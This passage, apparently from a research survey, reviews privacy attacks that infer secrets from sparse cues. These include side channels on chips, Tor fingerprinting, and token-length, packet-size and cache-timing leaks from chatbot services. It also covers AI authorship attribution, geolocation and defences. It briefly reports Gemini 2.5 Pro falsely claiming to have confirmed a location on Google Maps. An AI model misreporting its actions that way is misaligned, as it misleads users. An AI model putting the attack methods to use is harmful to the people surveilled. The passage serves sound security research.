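An error rate of 30% still leaves much of the text readable, since a person can often guess a word with a few wrong letters. Part of the gain came from using the signal's phase as well as its strength. Earlier systems discarded the phase, and when the team did the same, the error rate rose from 35.3% to 43.6%.

The cue was badly garbled but plentiful, since a receiver like the team's can collect hundreds of thousands of samples for each frame on the screen. The network needed training on similar equipment. In one example with a different screen resolution, the error rate was 50%. The network did poorly on symbols such as τ and π, which were rare in its training images. The antenna was fairly close to the cable, and the team didn't try to find out how far away the attack would work.

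After training on simulated signals, the network needed only about 88 real captures, a tenth of the full set, to reach an error rate of 35.0%. Without simulation, it needed all 882 to do about as well. The researchers could simulate the signals because they had worked out mathematically how the cable and receiver transform an image.

### Secret keys from chips

The power a chip draws depends slightly on the data it is processing, so measuring it during encryption can reveal the secret key. Electromagnetic emissions leak information in the same way. Harrison and colleagues note that researchers have also extracted a private key from the sound of a computer's processor.

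One measurement usually reveals very little, because the key's effect is small compared with the noise. An attacker therefore trains a neural network on measurements from a chip whose key is known. For each new measurement, the network estimates the probability of each possible value of a byte at some point in the calculation, and these probabilities favour some key values over others. When the attacker multiplies the probabilities for each key value across many measurements, the correct key value gradually stands out.

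Many researchers test their methods on ASCAD, a public dataset of electromagnetic measurements from a chip that mixes random numbers into its calculations to hide the key. In *Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures in Profiling Attacks*, Zaid, Bossuet and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on 50,000 of these measurements. The network then needed 191 new ones to recover one of the key's 16 bytes. A byte contains 8 bits, so each new measurement supplied about 0.04 bits on average.

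Each measurement is therefore a very weak cue, but an attacker who can keep measuring can collect as many as they need. The training and test measurements came from the same chip with the same key, which made the task easier than attacking a chip the network wasn't trained on.

### Recognizing people from Wi-Fi

A Wi-Fi receiver measures how walls, furniture and bodies distort the radio signal so it can correct for the distortion. Body shape and gait affect these measurements, and early systems identified people from hand-designed features of their walk. *WhoFi* (2025) trained a neural network to turn a short recording into a signature and compare it with others. The network matched recordings to the right person 95.5% of the time on a public dataset.

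The dataset contains only 14 people, each recorded on short walks through a test area. Picking one person out of 14 takes about 3.8 bits of information, far less than recognizing someone in a busy office building. An attacker would also need an earlier recording of the same person and a name to go with it. The walk is a sparse cue, but the result doesn't show that Wi-Fi can identify strangers.

Collecting the data may become easier. Many devices send the router short reports on how its signal arrived, which the router uses to aim its antennas. If the reports are unencrypted, an eavesdropper could read them without access to the router. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) treats the reports as a security problem and cites 2025 research on the privacy risks of sending them unencrypted.

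### Websites visited through Tor

Tor hides which websites people visit by encrypting their traffic and passing it through several volunteers' computers. An internet provider, or anyone else watching the user's connection, can still see when packets pass and in which direction. A page with many images produces a different pattern of packets from a page of plain text.

*Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) trained a neural network on such patterns, using about 1,000 visits to each of 95 websites. The network identified the site for 98% of new visits, and for more than 90% when a defence added dummy packets. The cue is fairly sparse, since the network uses a single page visit to choose among 95 sites, which takes 6.6 bits. But the attacker must first visit every site of interest many times, and repeat this as the sites change.

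Critics say such laboratory tests exaggerate the danger. Researchers typically load one page at a time, with the same browser, from a short list of sites. Real users open several tabs and mostly visit sites that aren't on the attacker's list, so most matches can be wrong. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies of real traffic and changing network conditions as evidence that laboratory accuracy may not hold in real use.

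A 2022 test by Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso on real Tor traffic supports the critics. An attacker could be over 95% accurate when monitoring five popular websites, but less than 80% accurate when monitoring 25. Researchers have since tried to make both the tests and the attacks more realistic. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024) provides a dataset of real visits, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) lists attacks designed for several open tabs or for changing conditions. Deep learning can clearly tell a few known sites apart, but the 98% figure is not the chance that an observer will identify an ordinary Tor user's next page.

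### Reading a chatbot's reply from word lengths

Chatbots usually send their replies one *token* at a time, so that users can start reading at once. A token is typically a word or part of one. Encryption hides each token's text but not its length. An eavesdropper sees the sentence "I have an itchy rash" as the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5, with each space counted as part of the word after it.

Lengths alone leave many possibilities. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) point out that a sentence with one unknown four-letter noun and one unknown five-letter noun has almost 800,000 solutions. They therefore trained a language model on about 550,000 chatbot replies to translate lengths into text. The first sentence is the easiest to reconstruct because AI replies have a recognizable style and often open with stock phrases. A second model reconstructed each later sentence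 using the one before it.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 29% for reconstructing responses and 55% for inferring their topics. Those figures cover only the opening segment of a reply, which is roughly its first sentence:

| Result | Opening segment | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Similar enough to count as revealing the topic | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Very similar in meaning | 28.9% | 5.5% |
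| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The standard for revealing a topic was also lenient. One result counted as a success even though the original reply was that alcohol can harm liver function and the model's version was that it can harm sleep patterns. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, but could easily draw a false conclusion about that person's condition.

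A typical sentence gives the attacker a list of only 17 or 18 small numbers. The attack works because the model has learned from public examples which sentences chatbots tend to write. The attacker therefore needs no earlier recordings of the victim.

### Detecting a topic from packet sizes and timing

Sending several tokens in one packet hides their individual lengths. Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that the pattern of packets can still reveal what a conversation is about. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 questions about it. They put each question to 28 models up to 100 times, and also asked the models 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained classifiers on the sizes of the encrypted packets and the gaps between them, holding back 20 of the 100 money laundering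 questions for testing.

They scored the classifiers with a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, where 100% is perfect. For 13 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored 98% or more. Classifiers usually scored much higher with packet sizes than with timing. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, sizes alone gave 98.6%, while timing alone gave at most 76.7%.

Real conversations about money laundering are much rarer than in this test, so McDonald and Bar Or projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could catch 20% of these conversations with 100% precision. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the research, adds that the volume and diversity of the data limit these estimates.

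For four of the 17 models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary conversations would produce that drop. The 100% therefore means only that the classifiers raised no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size. The true rate could still be as high as one false alarm per 800 ordinary conversations, in which case fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering.

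The target was also narrower than the word "topic" suggests. Many of the 100 questions were rewordings of "Is money laundering illegal?", which a model will answer in much the same way every time. Detecting a broad subject such as political dissent would be harder. The classifiers may also have relied on signs of who wrote a question, because a language model wrote all the target questions and people wrote the others. However, more training data kept improving the results for the one model on which the researchers tested this, and an eavesdropper could combine several conversations by the same person.

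A single encrypted conversation is a sparse cue, but to identify its topic, the attacker has to collect thousands of labelled examples for each topic and each AI service. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone has used the attack outside research.

### Padding, batching and fake packets

The simplest fix is to add random text to each packet, so that its size no longer matches the length of the token. Cloudflare did this in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues' research. McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers of all 28 models in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some providers declined or never replied. OpenAI adds a field of random length called "obfuscation" to its streamed responses, and Microsoft copied this in Azure.

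McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because it was hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft considers its padded service no longer at practical risk, despite a still-high score of 92.9%. The projections for rare topics give this view some support. Before any fix, a model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% when the attack had to catch a tenth of the target conversations. A small drop in the general score can therefore make a large difference when the topic is rare, although the small test sample makes this uncertain too.

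Each defence has a drawback. Sending tokens in larger groups worked better on most other models, but it makes text appear in bursts. Fake packets let text appear smoothly but double or triple the traffic. Padding hides the sizes but leaves the timing visible.

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the fixes leave many people unprotected. They examined seven common ways of building a chatbot service and found complete defences in only one. Many smaller companies build on a large provider's model and can't easily change how it streams text. In the team's attack, the attacker first uses the target app as an ordinary customer would and stores the conversations with the traffic they produce. The attacker then finds the stored examples most similar to a victim's encrypted traffic and uses language models to write a conversation that fits.

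On medical and legal apps, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, including the user's questions. Some of this may be common to most conversations in such an app, so an attacker could guess it without seeing any traffic. The attack also depends on many earlier recordings of the same app, so only the trace of the target conversation is sparse.

### Which model, and which agent?

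Network traffic can also reveal which AI model someone is using. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models, using 60 prompts in six categories. A classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and the prompt's category 76.7%, compared with 10% and 17% for random guessing. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

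These are laboratory results, like the early ones for Tor. The team ran the models on its own server, and the attacker had labelled traffic for every possible answer. The test used only ten prompts in each category, so it provides little evidence about how the attack would work across the range of questions people ask. Rewording the prompts made the models harder to identify but didn't hide them completely.

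*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) extended the idea to recognizing individual agents and then inferring facts about users from the agents they choose. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives its F1 score for identifying the agent as 0.866. The researchers got distinctive traffic by writing prompts that triggered each agent's main functions. Arbitrary questions often produced exchanges with few identifying features, so the attack may work less well on people who use an agent casually.

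### A timing leak that needs no eavesdropping

Some services leak information between customers. To save work, a server may keep its calculations for one person's prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same words, so the second reply begins sooner. An attacker can send guesses and measure the delay to find out whether someone else recently sent the same opening. Each guess reveals only whether it matched, but the attacker can make many guesses and extend the correct ones.

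*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) protects against this by delaying the start of a fast reply so that it looks like a normal one. The server still does less work and can serve other requests during the delay. The system also tracks how a customer's prompts branch from shared openings, which helps it distinguish systematic guessing from ordinary use. In tests on 500 samples and three models, it reduced the attack's success almost to the level of random guessing and caused shorter delays than the other defences tested.

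## Do these inferences come from reasoning or from stored knowledge?

A network that identifies keystrokes by their sound applies a link between sound and key that it learned in advance and stored in its weights. Language models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder to tell what produced the answer.

People have explained o3's photo guesses in two ways. The model may deduce the location from cues in the photo, as o3 seemed to do when it considered how dams had changed the Mekong's colour, or it may recognize places that its training data covered densely. The reader whose Kyrgyz landscape o3 placed in Colorado favoured the second explanation in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, guessing that the training data might contain 100 times as many pictures of Colorado's mountains as of Kyrgyzstan's. The strong benchmark scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which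 aren't reasoning models, also support that explanation.

### How a cue and stored knowledge combine

Let X be the truth, such as the country where someone took a photo. Let C be the cue, K the model's stored knowledge and A its answer. The mutual information I(X; A) is the average number of bits that the answer reveals about the truth. If the model has nothing else to go on, then:

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; C, K) = I(X; K) + I(X; C | K)

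The first part is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, which applies because the model computes its answer from C and K alone. Any random choices it makes while writing are unrelated to the truth, so they add no information about it. The second part splits the upper bound into two terms. I(X; K) is the information about X that the model has before seeing the cue, and I(X; C | K) is the information the cue adds beyond that knowledge.

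One GeoGuessr expert knows that bridges in Panama have yellow and black stripes at their ends. Suppose that no other country paints its bridges this way and that 64 countries are equally likely, so identifying the right one takes six bits of information. A model gains all six bits if it sees the stripes in a photo and has learned that they indicate Panama, but it gains none from either alone. The six bits therefore can't be divided between the photo and training.

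Reasoning affects how much of the available information reaches the answer. A model may fail to detect the stripes, or detect them but fail to retrieve what they mean. More reasoning can correct such failures and bring I(X; A) closer to the ceiling, but never above it. A web search can raise the ceiling because it adds a new observation, so a gain from searching is separate from a gain from reasoning.

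*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that classical information theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power, and argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited power. For example, a short seed determines every number a pseudorandom number generator produces, but the numbers look random to anyone who can't do the computation needed to recover the seed. Models have limited computing power too, so thinking for longer can make a previously useless cue useful. The ceiling still applies, because whatever the extra thought brings out was already implicit in the cue and the stored knowledge.

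### What each kind of test can show

Researchers can't divide the credit for an answer, but they can change one ingredient at a time and see how accuracy responds.

| What researchers use or vary | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private texts and photos | Whether the model had memorized the answer | Whether it knew the writer or place from elsewhere |
| Items newer than the training data | The same | The same |
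| Familiarity with the person | How far success depends on stored knowledge | Whether well-known people are also more distinctive |
| Reasoning effort | Whether more computation extracts more information | Whether the model is deducing or remembering |
| Written explanations | Which cues the model cites | Whether those cues produced the answer |

Using private and new test items guards against *contamination*, which occurs when test items or their answers appear in the training data. Models did well on the private and new texts that Desai and colleagues used, and on the locations in GeoGuesser Bench that had not been broadcast, so memorized answers can't be the main explanation. But models could still draw on related training data, since an unpublished review may resemble its author's published papers, and a new photo may show a street that also appears in old ones.

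Location programs can even succeed by recognizing the photographer. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenStreetView-5M, a large set of street photos that researchers use to train and test such programs. The test photos are all at least 1 km from any training photo, but 98% of them were taken by people who also took training photos. One person's photos often share a camera, shooting habits and a region, so recognizing the photographer reveals a lot about where a photo was taken.

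Jiang and colleagues divided the photos again so that no photographer appeared in both the training set and the test set. As a control, they made a training set of the same size by removing photos at random. PLONK, previously the best program on this test, named the right country for 73% of photos after training on the control set but only 47% after training on the set without the test photographers. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, moved into first and second place because the specialized programs' scores fell. These two models may also benefit from having seen the same photographers' public photos, and nobody outside the companies can test this by removing those photos from the training data.

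### Familiarity with the author

To measure a model's familiarity with a person, Desai and colleagues gave it only the person's name or username, asked twice for a rating from 0 to 3, and averaged the two ratings. For the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0, but it named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3. Across the team's texts, 45% were by writers Opus 5.5 rated at least 1.5, and those texts accounted for about 90% of its correct answers.

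Part of this pattern results from the task's design. A model without web access or a list of candidates can't produce a username it has never encountered, however well it reasons. The 0% result therefore shows that stored knowledge is necessary, but not that it is enough.

Another experiment by the same team showed that Opus often can't identify the writing of people it has heard of. Opus rated 385 of 565 Reddit accounts as familiar but could identify only 166 of those from their real comments. The researchers then gave Opus each username and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. When asked who had written these imitations, Opus named the intended user at least once for 45% of the 166 accounts it had identified, but for only 4% of the other 219 familiar accounts. Opus had apparently learned how some of these people write, but little more than the names of others.

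Familiar writers might also be easier to identify because they have more distinctive subjects or styles. Desai and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Reddit accounts with similar levels of activity. Opus identified 17% to 56% of the accounts it found familiar, depending on their activity level, and at most 14% of the others.

The researchers counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable recognized the reviewer, compared with 0.13 for number of papers and 0.11 for number of citations. Exposure in training therefore seems to matter more than prominence, although 0.31 is a modest correlation and Dolma is only a stand-in for Fable's training data.

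### When more effort helps to name an author

Desai and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, using 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. They grouped the accounts by each model's own familiarity ratings. The gains below are in percentage points, from the lowest effort setting to the highest:

| Familiarity | Fable 5.2, low effort | Fable 5.2, high | Fable 5.2, max | Fable's gain | Opus 5.5's gain | Gemini 4 Argon's gain |
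|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | +8.0 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 18.0% | 38.2% | +35.8 | +21.4 | +12.4 |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.1% | 84.9% | +11.9 | +14.5 | +6.8 |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.0% | −1.4 | +11.8 | +11.0 |

The gains cover only accounts with valid answers at both settings, so they don't exactly match the differences between the columns.

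All three models gained most on accounts they knew a little about. Fable's 36-point gain means it named about seven more of only 19 accounts, so the exact figure is uncertain. But chance is a less likely explanation because all three models show the same pattern.

More effort didn't help Fable with very familiar accounts, but it had little room to improve because it already named nearly nine in ten at low effort. Opus and Argon started lower and gained 11 to 12 points, so effort can help with well-known writers too. Fable named 8% of unfamiliar accounts, but only at the highest effort setting. It had probably stored more about those users than its ratings suggested, since it could produce their usernames.

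### Thinking as a way of remembering

More effort may improve a model's answers by helping it recall stored facts, not only by helping it deduce new ones. Research has found this effect on simple factual questions, which need no chain of deductions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored, but only 5% to 15% of those they hadn't. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Fable similarly gained a lot on slightly familiar accounts and only a little on unfamiliar ones.

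*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way reasoning can help a model retrieve stored knowledge. As the model thinks, it writes down related facts, which help it retrieve the answer, much as recalling a colleague's office can bring back their name. If the model invents facts as it thinks, its answer is more likely to be false. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by favouring chains of thought whose factual statements were all true.

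*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The test showed that such models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, although they don't need the instruction for mathematics or programming. The paper proposes training models to search their stored knowledge better, which would improve their answers without adding new facts.

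### When more effort helps to match accounts

Matching two accounts depends less on knowing the person, because the model has both profiles in front of it. It still needs general knowledge, such as how unusual it is for a nurse to keep snakes. Lermen and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in two of their tests:

| Test | Effort | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
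| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Low | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | High | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Film discussions on Reddit | Low | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Film discussions on Reddit | High | 8.5% | 2.8% |

In the LinkedIn test, extra reasoning effort helped only when the attacker wanted very few errors. This is probably because the effort setting affected only the final step, in which GPT-5.2 checked the match that a cheaper model had already picked from 100 candidates. If the cheaper model had picked the wrong account, GPT-5.2 could not find the right one, however long it reasoned. Careful checking could still separate true matches from near matches, which matters most at 99% precision.

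More reasoning effort raised recall at both levels of precision in the film test, where the evidence was much thinner. Two people may like the same film for similar reasons, so the model has to weigh small details of what they wrote. Recall at 99% precision doubled but stayed below 3%. Nearly half of these users had mentioned only one film in both places, and more reasoning can't make up for the missing evidence.

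### Why thinking adds less to photos

More effort doesn't reliably improve a model's guess about where a photo was taken. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 500 panoramas, each with a choice of four countries, usually neighbours. At high effort, GPT-5's accuracy fell by up to 2.5%, a change small enough to be chance. Web search didn't reliably help either, and GPT-4o's score fell by 13.2% with it. In a separate street-level test, where the images had more specific clues to look up, search improved scores by an average of 6.5% in relative terms.

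In the street-level test, models scored up to 42.7% higher on images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on images from the Chinese site Bilibili. Training data may explain part of this gap if models learned more about Western places, but the two sets of images may also differ in difficulty.

Long reasoning can even make inferences worse. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that reasoning to the same depth about every photo leads models to invent details and lowers accuracy. It proposes training a model to adjust the depth of its reasoning to how much a photo reveals about its location.

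Lee (2026), in *The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval*, found that reasoning helped little in a related task, matching items such as images, videos and text. Lee tested five models that write out reasoning before they represent an item as a list of numbers. Removing the reasoning reduced performance only slightly, and after a simple correction to the numbers, the benefit of reasoning was statistically significant for only two of the five. Most of the models' advantage seemed to come from how developers had trained them.

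Perception may be the main obstacle. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question requires counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. The test doesn't measure geolocation directly. It also consists of questions that at least one model had failed, so it can't show how often models misread ordinary photos.

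The information bound may explain why thinking would help so little. A model reasons about its encoding of a photo, not the photo itself. If the encoding loses a distant road sign, later reasoning can't recover it. The model may still guess what the sign looked like, but that guess comes from its prior. Zooming in can help because it lets the model encode that part of the photo again in more detail.

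### Do explanations show how a model reached its answer?

o3's written reasoning about Piper's beach reads like deduction. But a model can also recognize a place and then write a plausible justification. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, compared models' explanations with those of three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion. The players wrote 800 explanations for 500 street scenes, listing the features that had led them to their guess.

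A language model then scored each point in a model's explanation from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the expert's explanation. It also scored each of the expert's points for how well the model's explanation covered it. The explanation score combines the two averages.

| Source of the explanation | Correct country | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 90.0%–97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
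| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Four small open models | 58.4%–69.4% | 22.4–29.1 |
| Language model that never saw the photo | Not applicable | 18.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the country about as often as the weakest of the three experts, but its explanations scored 13 points below the experts' average. The small models' explanations scored only 4 to 11 points above those a language model wrote without the photo. However, the researchers had told that language model the correct city and country, so it could list features typical of the right place, while the small models often had the wrong country.

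The score measures agreement with an expert, so an explanation can score badly if it cites valid evidence that differs from the expert's. The experts scored only 57 when compared with one another. They also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. The automatic judge typically differed from human graders by about 12 points on a single explanation, although these errors partly cancel out over hundreds of explanations.

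But some of the models' explanations were clearly wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a white roadside post in Czechia for a German design and answered Germany. It correctly placed another scene in Ukraine, but claimed to have confirmed the location on Google Maps, which it could not search. Talreja and colleagues observed that in low-scoring explanations, models often jumped to a conclusion and then rationalized it. Models also tended to miss small features that experts relied on, such as distant snow poles.

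A poor explanation doesn't prove that the answer came from poor reasoning. Trevor Rainbolt, the professional GeoGuessr player, said he could "never explain" one of his seemingly impossible guesses, though he appeared to be using real skill. Models may have similar abilities that they can't put into words. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* points out that the reasoning that helps a model remember something doesn't have to be deductive or make sense to a human reader. Among the large models in *GeoRC*, GPT-4.1 had the best explanation score but the worst accuracy, so good explanations don't always accompany accurate answers. But false steps in reasoning can do damage, as Gekhman and colleagues found with invented facts.

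A convincing explanation can also cite a cue that had little effect on the answer, so researchers have to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this when they tested whether models could tell human writing from AI writing. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. They then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus changed at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose, and at most four on who had the ideas. Simply rerunning the test changed as many, so the dates had little effect. They had more effect on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which changed 30 of its verdicts on the ideas.

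Writing down evidence can improve a model's answer even if that evidence isn't an accurate record of how the model reached it. GPT-6.1 Sol became over 10 points more accurate at recognizing human ideas in AI-written prose when the prompt asked for observations before the verdict.

### How the balance differs by task

Some tasks require a model to know about a particular person or place, while others require only general knowledge of people and places. To name the author of a single text without help, a model needs stored knowledge of that author. More reasoning can help it recall an author it barely knows, but won't let it name one it has never encountered.

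Inferring someone's traits requires only general knowledge. If a commenter mentions making a hook turn, a model that has learned where drivers make these turns can place the commenter in Melbourne without having seen that person's writing before. Models can therefore infer traits for far more people than they can identify as authors from their writing. The deduction is often short, and the hard part is having learned the relevant fact.

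Reasoning plays its clearest role when a model links accounts, because the evidence is in the text it is given and the model has to decide whether the similarities could be a coincidence. The earlier search stages still limit what reasoning can achieve.

Models seem to identify the country where a photo was taken mostly by recognition. Finding the street may depend on reading a sign, remembering that particular street or searching for it. Reasoning can connect these steps, but it requires a legible sign or a stored memory.

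The networks that predict traits from retinal images and X-rays apply patterns learned in training to each new image, without writing out any reasoning. Their success shows that a model can make a surprising inference without deliberate deduction at the time of the question.

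## Can people foresee these inferences or prevent them?

People can hide only the clues they notice. A commuter who complains about a hook turn may not realize that it points to Melbourne.

### Guessing what a comment gives away

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can foresee what a model will infer. They chose 32 short comments from SynthPAI, the set of invented forum comments, that each pointed to only one of eight traits. Each of 240 American adults read four comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each trait, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

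On average, people rated the right trait as likely or very likely 48% of the time. Someone answering at random would do so 40% of the time, because those are two of the five options. People did best on location (67%) and fairly well on relationship status (over 60%). They did worst on occupation (21%) and scored 42% to 50% on the other five traits. Only 8% of participants spotted the right trait in all four comments (2.6% expected by chance), and 14% missed all four (13% expected by chance). People who often used chatbots did no better than others.

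The 40% baseline is flawed because someone who answered "very likely" to everything would score 100%. The researchers also calculated a fairer score, half of which depends on spotting the right trait and half on ruling out the other seven. Someone who always answered "likely" or always answered "unlikely" would score 0.50. The participants averaged 0.58, so they had only a little insight.

Some of the participants' misses were reasonable. One comment, "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!", supposedly reveals that the writer is single. GPT-4 invented the writer and the comment, so the survey partly measures whether people can predict a model's stereotypes. On the other hand, the participants knew that each comment might reveal something, and people chatting or posting online are rarely looking for that.

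There is less evidence from people's own data, but it supports the same conclusion. Most of the volunteers who read their own dossiers in Paleka and colleagues' study found something surprising. *Through Their Eyes* (2025), a study of what models infer from social media videos, cites earlier research in which people had only a vague idea of how such inferences work. People who could explore realistic advertising profiles of themselves became more interested in protecting their privacy. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) notes that earlier research on phone permissions hadn't examined whether people know that an app could infer their health from their calendar.

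### Rewriting a comment to hide a trait

After rating each comment, the participants learned which trait it revealed and tried to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer that trait. When the researchers ran the inference again, only 28% of their rewrites had prevented it. ChatGPT, given the same task, succeeded half the time.

Rescriber, a tool that finds and removes personal information, did worse. It flagged text in 78% of the comments. Replacing that text with placeholders hid the trait in 24% of these cases, and replacing it with vaguer words hid it in 12%. Its designers meant it to catch explicit details such as names, but the clue was often something else. In one comment it changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married.

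Rewrites can fail when they change the wording but keep the clue. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but few famous palaces have that story, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant succeeded by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, and leaving out the ornate decoration.

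The researchers examined 124 rewrites to see which strategies worked. Paraphrasing was the most common, but it hid the trait only 37% of the time. Deleting the clue worked 63% of the time, generalizing it 67% and making it ambiguous 71%. The researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are too high for rewrites in general. The ranking still makes sense, because a paraphrase keeps the facts that reveal the trait.

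Rewrites that hid a trait usually kept most of the original meaning. Most successful rewrites scored above 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity, though they scored lower than the unsuccessful ones. The test didn't include an attacker who adapts, for example by looking for signs of editing. It also used single comments, whereas someone with years of posts would have to find every clue to a fact in order to hide it.

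A model can help find those clues. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues had a model play the attacker and used its inferences to decide what to edit. This protected privacy better than widely used commercial tools and kept the text more useful, and human readers strongly preferred the results. However, the method can remove only the clues that its model finds, and a more capable model may later find others in text that is already public.

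### Disguising who wrote a text

Paraphrasing should work better against authorship attribution, where style is part of the evidence. In the rewording test by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon disguised the texts, then Opus 5.5 and Argon tried to name the authors:

| Texts | Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Public reviews | Both | 21%–24% | about 15% |
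| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewording removed nearly two-thirds of the correct answers on private reviews but only about a tenth on papers. A reworded paper keeps its topic, method and results, which can still point to a research group. The large drop on private reviews suggests that the reviewers' wording had done much to identify them, but only six people wrote the reviews, so rewording might protect other reviewers less.

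Rewording helps least for the writers a model recognizes most easily. Opus identified the writer of 32 of 34 stories by people it knew very well, and still identified 27 or 28 after rewording. Deleting old posts doesn't help against existing models, because what a model has learned stays in its weights.

Writers who use rewording lose their own voice and have to show the draft to another model. The rewording results also don't cover Fable 5.2, the strongest attacker. It named nearly twice as many Reddit commenters as Opus did from their original comments, so it would probably name more than 10% of them after rewording.

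### Replacing the telling clue in a photo

Photos are harder to protect by judgment alone. In the test by Luo and colleagues, lay people could locate only about a third as many as the best models. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this judgment in *Not Where You Think*. They collected 525 outdoor photos from around the world that had no famous landmarks or obvious clues to their location. They had two inexpensive models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, list the clues in each photo and narrow down the location step by step, with web search.

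When Gemini placed a photo within 1 km of its true location, the most common clues in its reasoning were signs (69% of photos), small street fixtures (66%) and building style (56%). For photos it could place only roughly, the clues were mostly the type of environment, plants and climate. Changing the clues gives better evidence of which ones mattered than reading the reasoning does.

The team compared four ways of doing that. Their own method, GeoShift, picks a false location with similar scenery and edits a few details to fit it. For a photo of a historic ship in San Diego, it renamed the ship, changed "California" to "Australia" on a sign and swapped the American flag for an Australian one. It also added a faint watermark naming Sydney. These are GPT-5-mini's results:

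| Change to the photo | Located within 1 km | Located within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Faint watermark naming a false place | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing the telling clues | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Asking an image generator to fit a false place | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing the clues prevented over a third of the street-level successes but hardly affected city-level ones. The rest of the scene was still enough to identify the city, much as the ghost story still pointed to Munich without the palace's name. To prevent city-level identification, GeoShift has to add false evidence that outweighs the true evidence.

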